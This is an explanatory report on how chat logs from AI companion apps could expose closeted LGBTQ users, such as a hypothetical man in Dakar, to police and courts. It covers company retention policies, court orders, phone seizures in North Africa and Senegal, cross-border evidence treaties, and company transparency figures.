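SAICC's *Companionship without privacy*, an early legal analysis of Replika, Character.AI and two other services, found that none of them stated how long it kept conversations. Replika now gives retention periods in months and names its advertising partners, but Character.AI still sets no period. Moussa can learn little from Replika's progress about the hundreds of smaller apps, some of which Mozilla found had been released without a proper website.

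### Why memory makes the record more revealing

A chat log is long and full of ambiguity. Over three months, Moussa, a user in Dakar, might mention that a colleague makes him laugh, that his aunt has stopped asking about marriage, that he has moved his lunch hour, and that he would hate his brother to borrow his phone. Each remark reveals little on its own. A companion that builds a memory connects them to improve later conversations, and may store the result as a single line such as "Is attracted to a male colleague, hides it from his family, lives in Dakar."

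With a stored summary of the chats, an investigator doesn't have to read a thousand pages or decide what a hint meant, and a thief who steals the database can search it for a single word.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It may also use remembered details to phrase a web search. OpenAI's examples are location and diet, but if a remembered relationship shaped a search in the same way, part of the user's secret would leave the chat.

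Memory also makes deletion harder. ChatGPT stores saved memories apart from the chats, so deleting the conversation in which Moussa mentioned his colleague may leave the memory in place, and deleting only the memory leaves the conversation. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, though a worried user could easily think it deletes the information. The summary that users can inspect does not show everything the system may draw on. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

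Replika keeps the text of a conversation for 24 months, but it keeps memories for as long as the account exists. By 2029 Moussa's hesitant sentence from 2026 should be gone, but a blunter version saved as a memory could still be on the server.

### What lengthens retention or ties a log to a name

A court can order a company to keep chat logs it would otherwise delete, as a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to do in 2025 in the newspapers' copyright case. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones. It also covered traffic from other companies' apps built on OpenAI's models, unless those companies had a zero-retention agreement, so it could affect people who had confided in one of those apps and never opened ChatGPT.

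OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, still requires the company to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

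If Moussa had confided in ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat that night, a copy would have stayed in storage while Senegal doubled its maximum sentence. If he had lived in Paris, the copy could have been deleted from that autumn. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and that the company would not give the data to the newspapers or the court "at this time". OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows that the case was still running a year later.

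Under another exception in the order, OpenAI agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with a list of news websites, wherever the user is. Several of the sites are Nigerian, including naijanews.com. A journalist there who asked a personal question from a work account may have left a record they cannot delete, in a country where 12 states prescribe death for same-sex acts.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over chat logs as well as preserve them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a judge upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified conversations, out of the tens of billions it keeps. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs. Removing account details does not protect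 people who have identified themselves in the text, as companion users often do.

Payment records are kept the longest. Replika keeps financial records for ten years from the end of the year of purchase, including the email address, the name on the invoice, the billing country and the country derived from the IP address. If Moussa subscribes this December and closes his account in January, the company will still have payment records at the end of 2036 showing that a named man in Senegal paid for an AI companion, though not what he said to it. OpenAI may also keep payment details and a record of the deletion request after deletion, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026).

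When a company offers a chatbot alongside other services, a user's account may be enough to identify them. According to Stanford Report (2025), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely merge chats with data from their other services, such as searches and purchases. Giving the chatbot a false name offers little protection if the user's everyday email is on the same account.

Age checks could tie a log to a name even more firmly, depending on their design. Where possible, Replika analyses a selfie on the phone. Otherwise the image goes to an outside company, Incode, which must destroy it within 24 hours, and Replika receives only an age band, the method and the time of the check. If both companies keep to this, the check adds almost nothing to Moussa's record. OpenAI also uses outside firms to verify age and identity. A small app that stored passport photographs next to its chats would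 be far more dangerous, and users cannot easily tell from the upload screen how an app will store their documents.

Safety systems flag the messages users write in their worst moments. A closeted man's despair and its cause often appear in the same message, such as "I would rather die than have my father find out." A filter built to detect suicide risk should flag that sentence, and a human reviewer may then learn the cause. Replika and OpenAI both combine automated detection with human review.

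OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. The alert gives the general reason but does not include the chat. It can still prompt a question that a closeted person is not ready to answer, so the choice of contact matters.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes sending a conversation to a separate review team when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. When it was published, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies police of imminent and credible threats.

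These systems can save lives, and people in Moussa's position may need them more than most. But a company that uses them cannot promise to ignore what its users write.

### China's rules for companion services

China has gone furthest in turning such practices into law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five bodies issued them, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, sets out the duties.

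Several of the rules protect users. Companies must encrypt interaction data, control access to it and let people copy or delete their chat history. They need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information, and they may not give chats to third parties unless the user explicitly agrees or the law provides otherwise. On paper, a user in Shanghai has a clearer right to delete a chat than Moussa has with Character.AI.

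Users must also supply their age and, where required, the name of a guardian or emergency contact, which adds to the record. If the service detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, it must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. For a closeted user, the emergency contact may well be a parent, and this requirement is not optional, unlike ChatGPT's trusted contact.

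The law also requires companies to keep network logs. These logs usually record connections rather than conversations, but they can show who used a companion and when. An older regulation on synthetic media requires real-identity verification and still applies alongside the new measures.

The measures forbid companions from spreading obscene content or content that violates "socialist core values". China does not ban same-sex relations, but the authorities have used obscenity law against writers of gay erotica, so a cautious company has a reason to watch for same-sex romance and block it. Services with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 active each month, must file safety assessments with the provincial internet regulator, and companies must cooperate with official inspections.

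The privacy duties therefore restrict companies and advertisers much more than they restrict the state, because the ban on sharing does not apply where another law requires disclosure. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to apply to services based outside China.

### Data-protection law and its limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing data on a person's sex life or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another listed exemption. SAICC argues that a companion service needs this consent even to store chats in which users mention their sexual preferences. That would cover Moussa's sentence if he lived in Lyon.

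Replika tells users not to share such information but acknowledges that they may do so anyway. Where the law requires explicit consent, the company treats users as having given it if they have seen the notice and continue to share sensitive details. This is a weak basis because valid consent must be specific and freely given, and it is hard to see how confiding in a product designed for that purpose meets either condition. ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Privacy Policy*, a machine-written summary, describes a similar approach at Character.AI, which expects users to reveal their sexual orientation but discourages it.

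Regulators can act on such weaknesses. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally banned Replika, though SAICC says the main trigger was the lack of age controls, not the storage of sexual confessions. The Garante later fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, which gives companies that want Italian customers a reason to take it seriously.

The GDPR does little for Moussa, a Senegalese user of an American app, because it mainly covers people in the EU and companies established there. Companies often offer the resulting protections only in places that require them, so his chats stayed under the New York hold, Replika may send out his hashed email address, and he can't opt out of training at Character.AI.

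Living in Europe would not fully protect Moussa either, because the GDPR does not bind foreign police. If he moved to Lyon, he could demand that Replika erase his conversations and complain to the French regulator if it refused. But if he flew home for a wedding with the app on his phone, no European authority could stop an officer in Dakar from reading the chats or order the police to destroy their copy.

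## How police use seized phones

An officer in Dakar who has Moussa's phone and can make him unlock it can read whatever Moussa can read, without asking the companion company for anything. In the cases researchers have studied, police gathered most of the digital evidence this way, though those cases involve messaging apps, dating apps and photos, not chatbots.

Two studies give the most detail. Rigot's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022) examines how police and prosecutors in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia build cases against LGBTQ people. She reviewed 29 court files from arrests between 2011 and 2020 and interviewed 20 defence lawyers and one case worker. Human Rights Watch's *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023) covers the same three countries plus Iraq and Jordan. It draws on 120 interviews, 90 of them with LGBT people whom officials or private individuals had targeted online.

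Local experts chose Rigot's files, and Human Rights Watch interviewed people who had already come to harm, so neither study can show how many arrests happen or what share of them involve a phone. Both are good evidence of what police do once they have a phone.

### How police get to the phone

Police often come across a phone when they are not looking for gay people. In five of the eight Lebanese files that Rigot reviewed, the case began with something else, such as a drugs inquiry, a complaint about a scratched car, or a man's attempt to buy military clothing, which Lebanese civilians may not do. In three of the nine Tunisian files, police investigated people who had come to report violence. One of them reported an assault by a former partner, and the prosecutor ordered both of them arrested for sodomy.

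People are also often targeted for their appearance. Officers stop people, especially trans women and feminine men, in the street or at checkpoints, and neighbours or hotel staff report visitors who look "suspicious".

Egyptian police also entrap people on dating apps such as Grindr. An officer or informant sets up a profile and chats until the target sends a photo or agrees to meet, often steering the conversation towards money because payment helps to prove debauchery in court. Other officers wait at the meeting place. One lawyer said the operation could take as little as a day, though the usual estimates were two to five days. Bedayaa, an Egyptian LGBTQ organisation, recorded entrapment in 47% of the cases reported to it in 2020. Street arrests fell from 69% to 27% of its cases that year, possibly because the pandemic kept people indoors.

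Human Rights Watch documented 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan entrapped people on Grindr or Facebook. The security forces arrested 16 of these people, and courts sentenced them to between one month and two years in prison. Appeal courts overturned 14 of the convictions and shortened the other two sentences.

Police can't entrap a man through a companion chatbot, because they can't pose as another user and wait for him to write. But if they lure him to a meeting through Grindr, they can seize his phone, which also has the chatbot on it.

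### Unlocking and searching

In all 45 arrests that Human Rights Watch documented, involving 40 people in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia, security forces searched the person's phone, mostly by force or under threat of violence. Rigot's interviewees said that to get into a locked phone, officers tell a suspect that a specialist will open it anyway, and that things will be worse for him if the specialist finds something. Officers also point the phone at his face or press his finger to the sensor. Some people give up the passcode under torture, and a court may later treat that as consent to the search.

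Legal limits on searches gave little protection. Police had no specific warrant for the phone in any of the 12 Egyptian files, and eight of the nine Tunisian files contained an illegal search. Almost all the lawyers said judges never exclude such evidence before trial.

The search needs little skill. An officer who finds a gay dating app may take names, photos and dates from it and look for the same people in WhatsApp, where a phone number links each person to a real identity. Otherwise he may start with the photo gallery and work back to the chats. Officers use the apps' search boxes to look for names, sexual words and, in Egypt, mentions of money. All 21 interviewees mentioned evidence from WhatsApp, and 22 of the 29 files included photos.

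Very little can be enough to interest police. Lebanese police found a contact saved as "honey", called the number and summoned the man it belonged to. He told them he was a married father of three and could not explain the nickname. In an Egyptian case, police added screenshots of the defendant using "she" and "her" to the file and treated them as evidence of prostitution. A trans woman who tells a companion app her pronouns creates the same kind of evidence.

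### From the screen to a confession

Most of the police in Rigot's cases took screenshots and printed them instead of extracting data with special software. In Lebanese stations without a printer, officers typed the messages into the minutes. Screenshots look convincing in court but are weak evidence of who wrote a message and when. In one Egyptian case, the screenshots were dated after the arrest, so the defence could argue that police had written the conversation themselves.

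Some former detainees told Human Rights Watch that when officers found nothing on a phone, they downloaded a dating app, uploaded photos and made up chats. A 25-year-old transgender woman from Jordan said police used her phone to message one another and then took screenshots of the messages.

In Lebanon, police often use a phone's contents to get people to talk before the case reaches court. People talk because they think they cannot deny what is on the screen. One lawyer there had never seen digital evidence in a court file, but the lawyer's clients always reported that police had searched their phones. Rigot found the highest conviction rates and longest sentences where prosecutors combined digital evidence with other evidence, especially a confession. The 29 files were hand-picked, so they show a pattern but cannot establish actual rates. The pattern is consistent with the fact that messages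 alone usually leave a gap in the proof.

Police then use the phone to find other people. Lawyers in all three countries said that anyone who had exchanged messages with a suspect was also at risk. The woman from Jordan told Human Rights Watch that officers took her friends' contact details from WhatsApp to entrap them too.

Human Rights Watch reviewed 23 judicial files and found that courts had acquitted most of the defendants on appeal. Five cases ended in convictions, with sentences of one to three years. Human Rights Watch also reported that another 22 people were detained but never charged, including one held for 52 days in a Lebanese police station. Some detainees described beatings and sexual assault. An acquittal months later does not undo detention, abuse or being outed to family.

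Blackmail victims also risk arrest if they go to the police. Human Rights Watch documented 17 cases in which private individuals extorted LGBT people through Grindr, Instagram or Facebook. Six of the victims went to the authorities, who arrested all six. A court in Jordan sentenced one of them to six months for "promoting prostitution online", and an appeal court reduced the sentence to one month and a fine. Someone blackmailed with stolen companion chats would face the same choice between paying and risking arrest.

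Rigot found no successful request for data to a messaging, dating or social media company in her cases, although she doesn't rule out that police had tried. Tunisian investigators did obtain call records from phone networks. She also found no use of tools that recover deleted data, though six of the lawyers suspected that police had some technical means of opening locked phones. On this evidence, the main danger to a closeted user before 2021 was an officer searching the phone by hand.

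### Senegal in 2026

The largest recent body of cases comes from Senegal, Moussa's country. The HIV Justice Network, which monitors prosecutions of people with HIV, keeps a chronology called *Senegal: Criminal prosecutions underway as crackdown on LGBTQ+ people continues* (2026). By the start of December it had counted over 386 people arrested since early February on allegations of "acts against nature". Prosecutors had charged at least 107 of them with deliberately transmitting HIV, solely because they had the virus.

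Most entries are translated reports from the Senegalese press, which mostly repeat what police and gendarmes told reporters. They are useful for dates, numbers and the investigators' account of their methods, but they are poor evidence that a confession was voluntary or that a group of friends was the "network" described in the headline.

The November entries describe gendarmes using seized phones to find more suspects. Early that month, gendarmes from Keur Massar, a suburb of Dakar, arrested six people. The gendarmes then searched the seized phones, found WhatsApp messages containing words of love and plans to meet, and took six more men into custody from 17 November. They had identified some of these men from the messages and others because a suspect had named them. A phone belonging to one of the first suspects led the gendarmes to four more, who were in custody by 21 November. One of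 these four had written to another man that he missed him and had sent him an intimate video.

Gendarmes had been using one suspect's phone to find others all year. In the spring they traced an electricity company employee through the phone of a religious singer. In Ziguinchor, in southern Senegal, they started in August with one hairdresser's phone and arrested 12 people, then used the contact lists on the seized phones to look for others. Phone searches in unrelated cases could also lead to charges. In March drugs officers arrested a man with ecstasy tablets and found sexual videos on his phone, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for same-sex acts.

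In Kaolack, police arrested three men on a beach at the end of August. All three denied the accusation, but admitted it after police found intimate messages between them on one man's phone.

Police often identified suspects by means other than seized phones. Many arrests followed names that suspects gave under interrogation, and others followed tip-offs, including one from a religious leader in Saint-Louis who reported his own son. In Thiès in October, an undercover officer arranged a meeting through a gay dating app. Police arrested four men, and the prosecutor later asked for eight years in prison for each. In July, officers searched the phones of two men they had found sitting on a beach at night. One phone contained nothing of interest, but its owner had already told police he was gay.

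Reporting blackmail was as dangerous in Senegal as in the Middle East. In June a man in Yeumbeul told police that two others had photographed him, threatened him with a machete and demanded 200,000 CFA francs. Police arrested all three men, searched the complainant's phone and used it to find three more suspects. The charges included blackmail and "unnatural acts".

Women are at risk too. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, reports that police arrested eight women in late July on accusations of lesbianism and calls them the first women targeted, but the HIV Justice Network's chronology dates the first arrest of a woman to February.

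### Whether the forensics have changed

Senegalese investigators appear to use more specialist help than the police in Rigot's cases. In March they sent a suspect's phone to a national cybercrime centre, which identified a student from his messages. In June they sent a phone and a computer to the police's cybercrime division. In August, police in Rufisque looked through some phones on the spot, then asked the same division to analyse all the phones and a tablet.

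That is a difference in who does the work and how routinely, but it is less clear that the technique is new. Press reports credit "sophisticated tools" without naming any, and none describes officers recovering deleted messages or getting chats from a company. One November report describes investigators "intercepting" WhatsApp messages, but it also describes them going through seized phones, which is much easier than breaking WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption.

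Rigot studied other countries and finished her interviews in 2020, so comparing her cases with the Senegalese ones can't show that Senegal's police changed their methods. She did see signs of a shift in Egypt, where technical experts had begun to testify in the economic courts and could link a conversation to a particular SIM card or Wi-Fi connection.

The specialists could make police either more or less likely to find Moussa's companion chats. Extraction software copies data from a phone and produces a report, so it could turn up a companion app that an officer flicking through WhatsApp would never open. But if the app fetches its history from the company's server, the copy might contain only fragments, while an officer who tapped the icon would see the full history.

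### What the courts did, and who stayed away from clinics

In the largest Senegalese case, an investigating judge ruled on 99 people on 7 August. He dropped the HIV transmission charges, cleared 28 defendants completely and sent the other 71 to trial for offences including "acts against nature". The Human Rights Foundation reports that he found too little evidence for the dropped charges, and that the defendants had been detained since February. The prosecutor appealed.

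Smaller cases have moved faster. In Tambacounda, police arrested 35 people in October after catching two students in a school toilet, and the court began sentencing within days. It imposed sentences of two to seven years, the longest on a school pupil, and acquitted several others, including a music teacher, because of reasonable doubt.

The arrests also led other people to avoid HIV treatment centres. Reuters' *HIV patients in Senegal skip treatment, fearing arrest amid anti-LGBTQ crackdown* (2026) reports unpublished figures from the government's AIDS council. Across 22 centres, the number of patients fell from 2,425 in January to 1,803 in February, a drop of 25.6%, or about 18% per day because February is three days shorter. Two months of data would be thin evidence alone, but more than 50 men who have sex with men also told the council that they were avoiding the centres for fear of denunciation,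 arrest or harassment.

After the first 12 arrests, an activist told Human Rights Watch that community health workers were extremely worried about what would happen if police found their contact details on the detained men's phones. Having HIV medication is also dangerous, since gendarmes seized boxes of it when they searched suspects' homes and workshops in November.

Some people who no longer dare to visit a clinic may ask a chatbot about treatment instead, though nobody appears to have measured this. If they do, their fear of clinic records is leading them to create chat logs.

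### No chatbot in the known cases

No entry in the HIV Justice Network's chronology mentions an AI chat. The evidence that Rigot and Human Rights Watch describe consists of photos, messages, dating apps, social media posts and physical objects. None of these sources documents a prosecution for homosexuality that used a chatbot conversation.

The absence of chatbot logs from the two older studies means little, because Rigot's last case file dates from 2020 and Human Rights Watch published its findings a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their absence in Senegal is more informative, since by 2026 chatbots were common and gendarmes were examining dozens of phones. It suggests that police find what they want on WhatsApp and have had little reason to look further.

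Police may have read chatbot logs without this being reported. Reporters write up what investigators choose to tell them, and "analysis of the phone" could cover any app on it. If the Lebanese pattern holds, a log that frightened someone into confessing would not appear in the case file. The risk from phone seizures is therefore a reasonable inference from how police treat other apps, but it has not yet been documented.

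### What an officer would find in a companion app

Suppose police stop Moussa for an unrelated reason and make him unlock his phone. They look first at which apps he has. Rigot's interviewees said that police treat a gay dating app as close to a confession, whereas a general app, such as ChatGPT, is only a reason to look inside. A dedicated companion app is more awkward because the officer may wonder who the companion is. If Moussa has given his companion a man's name and face, the officer may see them on the app's first screen.

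A notification preview may out Moussa before the officer opens the app. After opening it, the officer can scroll through the chat history or go straight to the memory page, if there is one.

The officer could also search by questioning the chatbot, which no messaging app has offered. He could type, as Moussa, "Remind me who I'm in love with", and the chatbot might reply with a name from its memory. It might also invent one, and the officer would have trouble telling the difference. In a screenshot, the reply would look much like the rest of the log.

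Compared with a WhatsApp conversation, the log would help police in some ways and hinder them in others.

| | WhatsApp conversation | Companion chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | A person with a phone number, whom police can arrest | Software |
| Feelings | Often hinted at, joked about or left out, since both people know | Often stated and explained, since the chatbot knows only what the user tells it |
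| Other people | Those in the conversation, in their own words | Anyone the user describes, in the user's words only |
| Proof of an act | Sometimes, through plans to meet or photos | Weak without other evidence; the user may be making it up |
| Second copy | On the other person's phone | On the company's server |

Senegalese gendarmes have relied on tracing one person to the next, but a chatbot has no phone to seize and cannot confess or name other lovers. Yet Moussa may have told it his colleague's name, which is probably also in his contacts. The officer can search WhatsApp for that name and find a year of friendly messages that would have looked innocent without the log. The companion log may prove little by itself but still change how police interpret everything else on the phone.

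Moussa could say that he was only playing a part. The student whom the cybercrime centre identified in March made a similar claim. He had written to another man about belonging to the LGBTQ community and had discussed a date, but he told gendarmes that he was not gay and had been pretending in order to get money. The gendarmes also found gay images and videos on his phone, and sent him to the prosecutor.

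Police could also fabricate a companion log more easily than a WhatsApp exchange. Faking a WhatsApp exchange takes a second account, and if police attribute the messages to a real contact, that person's phone can be checked against them. With a companion app, an officer only has to type on Moussa's phone, and the chatbot will reply in the same tone and with the same pet names it uses with Moussa, following months of real conversation. The best evidence of fabrication would be the messages' timestamps, which would fall after the arrest. If police photographed the screen without the time showing, Moussa's lawyer would have to get the timestamps from the company's server in California.

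## How governments get chats from companies

A prosecutor could also use the server records that could help Moussa's lawyer. How easily a government can get them depends mostly on where the companion company is. A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over a log. If the company is abroad, the government has to ask the company or another government, and either can refuse.

### A warrant or subpoena at home

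Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT are all American products, so American legal procedure also affects their users in other countries. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, American police need a search warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a user's chats. A subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge's approval, is enough for "non-content" data such as a name, email address or payment record. Every request must identify the account and the period, so an investigator can't ask for a list of everyone in Texas who has mentioned abortion pills.

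OpenAI accepts warrants under local as well as federal law, so an investigator in a state that bans abortion can serve one, although California restricts what its companies may hand over in such cases. Police who don't have a warrant yet can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. If the user deletes a chat during that time, OpenAI still has it when the warrant arrives.

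In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed what was probably the first federal warrant for ChatGPT data to become public. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025), published in Forbes, reports that Homeland Security investigators were struggling to identify the administrator of a child abuse site. They turned to OpenAI after the administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. This was probably not the first such request OpenAI received, because the company had already counted 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024. Police could use the same method to identify somebody who posts a chatbot's advice about coming out on an anonymous forum, if the wording and date were enough to find the account.

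In an American trial, prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own words against them. American courts protect what a patient tells a psychotherapist, but the protection depends on the listener being a professional, so a user who treats a chatbot as a therapist can't count on it.

Opponents in private lawsuits can also try to get chats. In April, OpenAI (2026) published a procedure for civil subpoenas, under which it notifies users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. A husband fighting for custody of his children might use a subpoena to look for proof that his wife is a lesbian. He would have to persuade a court that the chats were relevant, and any disclosure could out her even if she won custody.

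### A request through a treaty

A mutual legal assistance treaty lets one country's authorities ask another's to collect evidence. If prosecutors in Dakar wanted Moussa's log from California under such a treaty, they would write to the US Department of Justice. Its lawyers would ask an American judge for a warrant, and the company would give the log to the US authorities, who would send it to Dakar. Without a treaty, a Senegalese court could send a "letter rogatory", a formal request to a foreign court, which is usually slower.

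Many countries help only if the alleged conduct would be a crime in both places, a test called dual criminality. The offences don't need to have the same name. The test gives different results for the charges that gay men face in Senegal and in Egypt.

| Charge in the request | Conduct behind it | Also a crime in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| "Acts against nature" | Private sex between consenting men | No; the Supreme Court ruled such laws unconstitutional in 2003 |
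| Promoting homosexuality | Writing approvingly of same-sex love | No; the constitution protects it as speech |
| "Debauchery" | Sex for money | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Deliberately transmitting HIV | Sex without telling a partner about an infection | Yes, in many states |

A request that honestly described Moussa's case would fail, even though some American states still have unenforceable sodomy laws on the books.

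The last two rows are the weak points. Egyptian police steer some entrapment chats towards money, and a request built on one of those would describe something that American police also arrest people for. The HIV charges in Senegal rest on infection alone, but an American official who saw only the charge might think it resembled an American offence. An American judge would still want evidence that a crime had probably taken place, and in the largest Senegalese case even the local judge found too little evidence.

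If a request succeeded, the log would contain more than the part about HIV. Treaties commonly forbid the receiving country to use evidence in any other case without permission, but to enforce this, the United States would have to find out that Senegal had broken the rule.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The United Nations adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, partly to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence between countries. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The convention takes effect after 40 ratifications and so far has three.

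*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires governments to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that the crime need not involve computers. The laws against same-sex acts in Senegal, Niger and Burkina Faso all qualify. Of the two offences that Trinidad and Tobago's government lost last month, buggery, which carried five years, would have qualified, but gross indecency, which carried two, would not. A parliament can therefore bring a morality law within the convention by raising its maximum sentence.

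It is less clear whether a chatbot company counts as a "service provider" under the convention. The definition covers anyone who gives users "the ability to communicate" through a computer system, and talking to software may not be communicating in the sense the drafters meant. But the rules on assistance also cover stored electronic data in general, so a company would be unwise to rely on falling outside the definition.

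A government may refuse a request about someone like Moussa if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its "essential interests". It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish a person for their sex, race, language, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions. Sexual orientation and gender identity are not on that list. Lawyers could argue that "sex" includes orientation, as the UN Human Rights Committee held about another treaty in *Toonen v. Australia* in 1994, but a government can ignore that argument.

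These grounds permit a refusal but don't require one. A separate article requires governments to apply the convention consistently with international human rights law, but many of the governments concerned deny that this law protects gay people. Hostile governments with similar laws could therefore help each other freely, as EFF warned while the treaty was still a draft. One may even send another information it didn't request. If Moussa's app kept its chats in such a country, neither the California courts nor dual criminality would block their disclosure.

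Human Rights Watch (2021) warned that "morality clauses" had already led to arrests of women and LGBT people for what they said online, and that a UN cybercrime treaty might make such prosecutions look normal. During the negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that the draft left human rights safeguards to each country's domestic law. According to Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, Iran forced late votes to remove several of the safeguards the treaty does contain and lost every one. In the *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime*, epicenter.works asks governments to close the main gap by making dual criminality a condition of all cooperation. That would protect only people whose data is in a country without such morality laws.

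For now, governments rely on older treaties. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has 82 members, including the United States and at least one hostile government, Nigeria's. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that this convention too lets members refuse requests on grounds of political persecution.

Russia proposed the UN convention and wanted it to be much broader. Governments will meet in January 2027 to discuss a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that Russia's draft includes extremism and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The Russian government has designated the gay and transgender "movement" extremist. If other countries made extremism an offence in their own law because of the protocol, a Russian request could pass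 a carelessly applied dual-criminality test without mentioning homosexuality. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, so Russia is unlikely to get everything it wants.

### Requests sent directly to the company

Foreign police may also write directly to the company instead of using diplomatic channels. OpenAI's American company, which serves most users, "may" answer if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and if disclosure is consistent with US law, human rights norms and its own policies. Otherwise it refers the police to those channels. American law restricts what companies may give foreign governments directly, especially the content of messages, unless the foreign government has a special agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do.

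A direct request is therefore more likely to produce a user's name than a conversation, but the name can be enough. If police in Dakar already have a screenshot of an anonymous man's chat with his AI companion, they need only his email address from the company to identify him.

OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The warning would give Moussa time to find a lawyer or leave the country. But it would arrive by email or on his phone, and if a brother saw it first, Moussa could find it hard to explain why the police want his ChatGPT data.

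### Emergencies, and what companies report themselves

OpenAI can disclose data without a legal order if police persuade it that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police must describe the danger, say why there is no time to get an order, and explain how the data would help. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

A police request for chats can do harm even when the danger behind it is real. Suppose Moussa quarrels with his father and disappears for two days. His father reports him missing and truthfully tells police that he has talked of killing himself. The police ask for his recent chats to find him, and they learn from the chats what the quarrel was about, which outs him.

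Companies also report users without waiting for police to ask. As described earlier, OpenAI notifies police of imminent and credible threats. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, updated its consumer privacy policy effective 8 July 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' regulatory briefing *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, the updated policy lets the company give conversations to law enforcement without a court order, based on its own "good faith belief". The change covers the free, Pro and Max plans, but not business accounts or apps built on Claude.

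The case for companies reporting chats to police is strong, because a warrant or an emergency request helps only when police already suspect somebody. If a man tells only his companion chatbot that he plans to attack a school, only the company can warn the police, and people do tell companion chatbots such things.

Looking for threats means that more people's chats get read. A company has to run its filters over everybody's conversations, and staff then read what the filters flag. Real plans are rare, so most of the chats they read will be harmless. Suppose ten in every ten million conversations contain a real plan, and a very good filter catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 10,000. Reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless conversations to find the nine. These numbers are invented. A less accurate filter would make the ratio much worse, and companion chats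 are full of role play and rage that a filter could mistake for real plans.

Closeted people have particular reason to write things that look like threats. "I'll kill my cousin if he tells my father about us" is both a threat and a confession, and a reviewer can't assess the threat without reading the confession. A reviewer who thought the cousin was in danger would have to decide whether to contact police in a country that would arrest the writer for being gay. OpenAI's emergency rules have no exception for such countries. A reviewer could report the threat and leave out the reason for it, but police who questioned the writer would probably ask why they made it.

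Companies report child abuse material far more often than governments request chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 870 for every government request for chats. Companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to police. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made in the same period, 12,614 came from comparing uploaded files with known images, which doesn't require anybody to read the conversation.

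### What the companies' figures show

Government requests to OpenAI are still few but growing fast. The table combines OpenAI's counts with Anthropic's. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 (10) | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
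| Non-content | 57 (43) | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Emergency | 1 (1) | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose almost sixfold in a year and then nearly doubled in six months. OpenAI was also gaining users, and police were learning that chatbots hold evidence, but the totals don't show how much each contributed to the rise. OpenAI disclosed data from 17 accounts in response to content requests in late 2024 and from 84 a year later, so each request typically concerned one or two people. These figures exclude US national security demands, which OpenAI may publish only as a range. For the second half of 2025, that range was 0 to 249.

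Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. The 22 requests in the table and seven requests to preserve data came in the second half.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic breaks these figures down by country, so OpenAI's 75 requests could all have come from American police, or some could have come from Egypt. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, does report disclosure requests by country. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same by adding a column, and it would be the most useful single figure for judging the risk to people like Moussa.

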